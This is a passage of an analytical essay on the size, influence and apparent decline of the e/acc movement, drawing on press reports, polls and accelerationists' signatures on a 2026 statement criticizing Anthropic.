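Accelerationists also accuse their opponents of belonging to a cult. After the Molotov attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and he attached a photograph of Charles Manson. The man charged with the attack had named Eliezer Yudkowsky as an influence. Unlike Manson, who had his followers commit murder, Yudkowsky condemned the attack and said that only law can prevent extinction.

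Other writers apply the religious label to both sides, and if it fits both, it gives no reason to choose one over the other. Farrell calls them two cults descended from science fiction, and Epstein compares them to "sects or denominations". *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității*, an opinion piece in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, says the new religion has a single commandment, "accelerate", but warns that pessimists can also turn guesses about the future into dogma.

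Comparing e/acc to a religion also draws attention away from what accelerationists and AI safety advocates disagree about. Brennan likens the two camps to rival kinds of Lutherans, but also points out that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or end material scarcity. People can test these expectations against what AI systems do, regardless of how much comfort either side gets from its beliefs.

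## How large the movement was and whether it has declined

Nobody can formally join e/acc, so it has no membership list. People who say the movement was once large, or that it is now dead, are mostly describing what they saw online. They also tend to confuse how many people called themselves e/acc, how far its ideas spread, and whether anybody acted differently because of them. Fewer people can use the label even as the ideas spread, and the ideas can become well known without much effect on what people do.

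### Tags, followers and parties

The best measure of how many people identified with e/acc would be a count of X profiles with the tag every few months, but nobody seems to have published one. Journalists recorded a few numbers in late 2023 and early 2024. Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* mentions that the AI engineer Rohan Pandey organized a gathering of about 65 people, including well-known founders and investors.

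| Measure | Figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the Jezos account, December 2023 | About 50,000 | Critics and reporters follow accounts too |
| San Francisco club night, November 2023 | Hundreds of people | Some may have come for Grimes, who performed |
| Pandey's gathering, reported in February 2024 | About 65 people | A single event |

If between a tenth and a half of the account's followers were supporters, that makes 5,000 to 25,000 people. Some supporters presumably didn't follow the account. A reasonable guess is that thousands of people identified with e/acc at its height, and that hundreds were keen enough to go to an event.

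The informal Twitter poll in which supporters split about evenly between left and right gives a picture of the movement's political makeup but doesn't measure its size. Asparouhova suggested in The New Atlantis that the poll might be meaningful because the movement was still so close-knit and online. But people chose whether to answer, and outsiders could vote. The poll is still some evidence that e/acc wasn't simply a right-wing movement from the start.

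Malcolm Collins, a leader of the pronatalist movement, which wants people to have more children, looked for allies in e/acc and was disappointed. He told Dodds that e/acc didn't seem to have "conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that." He was exaggerating slightly, since there had been Pandey's gathering and Tan's panel, but a new supporter did have almost nothing to join.

Search data could help show whether interest in e/acc has declined, but not how large the movement was. Google Trends scales each search term against its own peak, so it could show that interest had fallen by 90 percent without showing whether the peak was ten thousand searches or a million. Searches for "accelerationism" would also include those by people reading about terrorism. A survey of engineers would be more useful, especially if its questions covered e/acc's main claims without naming the movement,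 because it would then also count people who agree with the claims but dislike the label.

### How far the ideas spread

Press coverage gives the impression that e/acc is still influential. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), which Texas Public Radio published in September as a guide to the factions, begins with effective accelerationists and what it describes as the more nationalistic "tech right". In October, Adevărul called e/acc one of the most influential ideologies of the age.

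But the guide also says that people with an aggressively optimistic view of AI are "often referred to as" effective accelerationists. Journalists can therefore apply the name to people who have never used it, so press mentions can rise while the number of self-described supporters falls. A simple count of articles would also include Homeland Security News Wire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia*, which discusses Silicon Valley's accelerationists under the heading "extremism", along with left-wing and right-wing groups that it says want a totalitarian order.

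Some skeptics think journalists have sustained e/acc. A reporter who wants to balance a story about AI safety needs an opponent to quote. The typical opponent may be an engineer who has heard of the risks but never thought much about them, and Beff Jezos is more interesting to read about. This is plausible, and it would explain why the same few accelerationists keep appearing in the coverage.

Some of the movement's vocabulary is still in use, though the e/acc tag has faded. After Trump signed his order on AI in June 2026, Dean Ball called it a significant loss for the "Sacks/accelerationist wing" of the administration, as quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. He used "accelerationist" as an ordinary name for a political faction, without referring to e/acc's ideas about thermodynamics or the Kardashev scale.

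Open models also have wide support without the e/acc label. Hundreds of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed an open letter in July 2026 in favor of a permissive policy toward open-weight models, according to The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*. E/acc's supporters wanted this too, but programmers were defending open source decades before e/acc existed, and many of the companies have commercial reasons to support it, so the idea would probably be just as popular if e/acc had never existed.

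### Whether anyone acted differently

The movement's effect on government policy is doubtful, since other motives explain most of the decisions its supporters liked. Its effect on companies is a little easier to check, because accelerationists once threatened a boycott.

In August 2024 Anthropic gave cautious support to an amended version of SB 1047, the California bill that accelerationists were fighting. Garry Tan warned the company that its customers were "actively paying attention to how decelerationist your policy people make you." The newsletter essay *E/acc Cancel Culture?* endorsed his position and listed targets it considered suitable for boycotts or ostracism, including Scott Wiener, Dan Hendrycks and Anthropic as a whole. It advised against punishing anonymous accounts and people who were trying to stay out of politics, because such campaigns easily spread to innocent people.

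If any customers left, the loss was too small to notice. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The threat might still have made some companies more careful about what they said on regulation, but that would be much harder to detect.

Employees of the leading laboratories are another group that e/acc might have persuaded. Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including some senior executives, asked the US government in July to help build the tools needed to pace AI development. The four companies employ many times that number, and those who didn't sign may be content with the current speed. But signing the request shows more commitment than adding an e/acc tag to a profile, and it suggests that the signers don't share e/acc's opposition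 to slowing AI development.

E/acc probably had smaller effects that nobody recorded. Some people must have met a co-founder at a party or felt encouraged to leave a dull job, as Jezos hoped they would.

### The case that e/acc is dead

Many people in 2026 thought e/acc had mostly disappeared. One essayist that year found little or no mention of it on X or on popular technology podcasts, and placed its last peak in the summer of 2024. The essayist wrote that the remaining supporters had stopped celebrating a future technology and were arguing about who was using it better. Another observer recalled large e/acc meetups in London that no longer take place, although smaller ones continue under other names.

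The essayist thinks this happened because the belief stopped setting people apart. In 2022, someone who thought AI would change everything was one of a few insiders. Once ChatGPT was an everyday tool and everyone agreed that AI mattered, saying so earned no status. Engineers had also seen a flood of mediocre AI products, which made it harder to feel part of something grand. Early internet users had similarly lost their special identity when everyone else went online.

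This probably explains why many people dropped the tag, particularly those who had used it to express excitement about AI. The explanation is weaker for those who used the tag to oppose restrictions, because that position was more contested in 2026 than in 2022. Texas Public Radio describes a debate over AI's dangers that peaked in September, so someone who publicly demanded faster development that month would have stood out.

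The evidence that the movement disappeared is also weak. X shows each user a different selection of posts, so a person who stops reading accelerationists will soon see fewer of their posts. Podcasts still covered the subject in 2026, when Verdon debated Buterin, Hsu interviewed Verdon, and Shapira debated Lumpenspace. These episodes show that the argument still had an audience, though Verdon appeared in two of the three.

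### Rival explanations

Some people think e/acc faded because it got what it wanted. Trump's first year back in office gave supporters much less to protest against. But if the essayist is right that the movement peaked in the summer of 2024, the decline began before Trump won. Supporters also didn't get everything they wanted, since the government held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. If the movement had gone quiet only because it had less to protest, this should have revived it, but there was no obvious revival.

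Another explanation is that e/acc became too closely tied to Trump. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him in July 2024, which fits the supposed date of the peak. If about half of e/acc's supporters were on the left, many of them now had a reason to remove the tag. Supporters on the right later had a reason to be embarrassed too, when the president their allies had backed began restricting AI models. 404 Media treated e/acc's trouble as self-inflicted. If this explanation is right, supporters on the left should have quit first. A second poll of supporters could test that, but there doesn't seem to be one.

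The third explanation is that the public turned against AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults said AI is developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. But one poll can't show a change, and e/acc was never a mass movement that needed majority support. Eight percent of US adults is more than 20 million people, far more than ever put "e/acc" in a profile. Unpopularity may have helped at first, since Jezos recruited engineers who felt the rest of society despised them. A change of mood among technologists would have hurt e/acc more, and the petition from the laboratories suggests there may have been one.

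Collins had noticed by early 2024 that e/acc gave its supporters little to do. An effective altruist can donate, work at a charity or apply for a grant, but an e/acc supporter could mostly just post, or build a company they might have built anyway. Movements without regular tasks or institutions tend to lose people once the novelty wears off. This simpler explanation seems at least as important as the political ones, and it would have applied whoever won the 2024 election.

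### Where the leading figures stand

Verdon was still defending e/acc in his interview with Hsu in July 2026. He is more its spokesman now than in 2023, when he and Bayeslord usually appeared together. Bayeslord discussed the movement with Asparouhova on the podcast Upstream in 2024, but Verdon represented it against Buterin.

Andreessen still wants fewer rules for AI and has spent heavily on elections to get them. Texas Public Radio places him in the tech right, along with Horowitz and Sacks, because of their emphasis on American dominance. His label has changed more than his opinions, since he was already writing in 2023 that America had to beat China. Since writing his manifesto, he has become more cautious about how quickly AI will change society.

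### Why accelerationists signed a statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories at the start, and the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reported more than 1,000 signatories in total later that month.

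Verdon signed it, and Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists him as "e/acc's Beff Jezos". George Hotz, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2023, also signed, as did Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who want AI development slowed or stopped. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* cites Gizmodo's observation that Anthropic had united accelerationists with their opponents.

Hendrycks told reporters that the signatories agree on almost nothing except that Anthropic's talk of safety contradicts its race to build more powerful systems. People can object to the same contradiction for opposite reasons.

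The wording also matches e/acc's older complaints. The statement says Anthropic has "lobbied for self-serving regulation" and is trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good." Jezos had complained since 2022 about people who wanted to be AI's gatekeepers, and e/acc's name mocks people who claim to know what the greater good requires. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." The accusation was popular among accelerationists, though Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere in their fears. Anthropic later declined to sign the July 2026 letter on open models, saying such models could enable catastrophic cyberattacks or bioweapons.

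The phrase "self-serving regulation" covers opposite complaints about Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety accuses the company of resisting SB 1047, whereas accelerationists had wanted to boycott it for being too friendly to the bill. Exame describes a position between these two, in which Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, without formally endorsing the bill.

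The complaint about racing is harder to reconcile with e/acc. The *Notes* look forward to a "technocapital singularity", and AI that improves itself is the most obvious route to one. Verdon could say that he objects only to a single company reaching it first while urging restrictions on everyone else. That would fit his hope for many competing developers, but the text he signed treats the race itself as reckless. Anthropic defends its looser safety policy by arguing that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, which is closer to an accelerationist argument.

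Some signatories had commercial reasons to criticize Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded its competitor xAI. Verdon's commercial interest is less clear, because Extropic makes chips that a company like Anthropic might one day buy.

Two well-known accelerationists do not represent the whole movement, and other opponents of AI regulation disliked the statement. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* called it the work of "doomers" who want to halt American innovation, and accused the organizations behind it of attempting a power grab of their own. Verdon had made the same accusation against such people for four years and had once backed out of a debate with Hendrycks.
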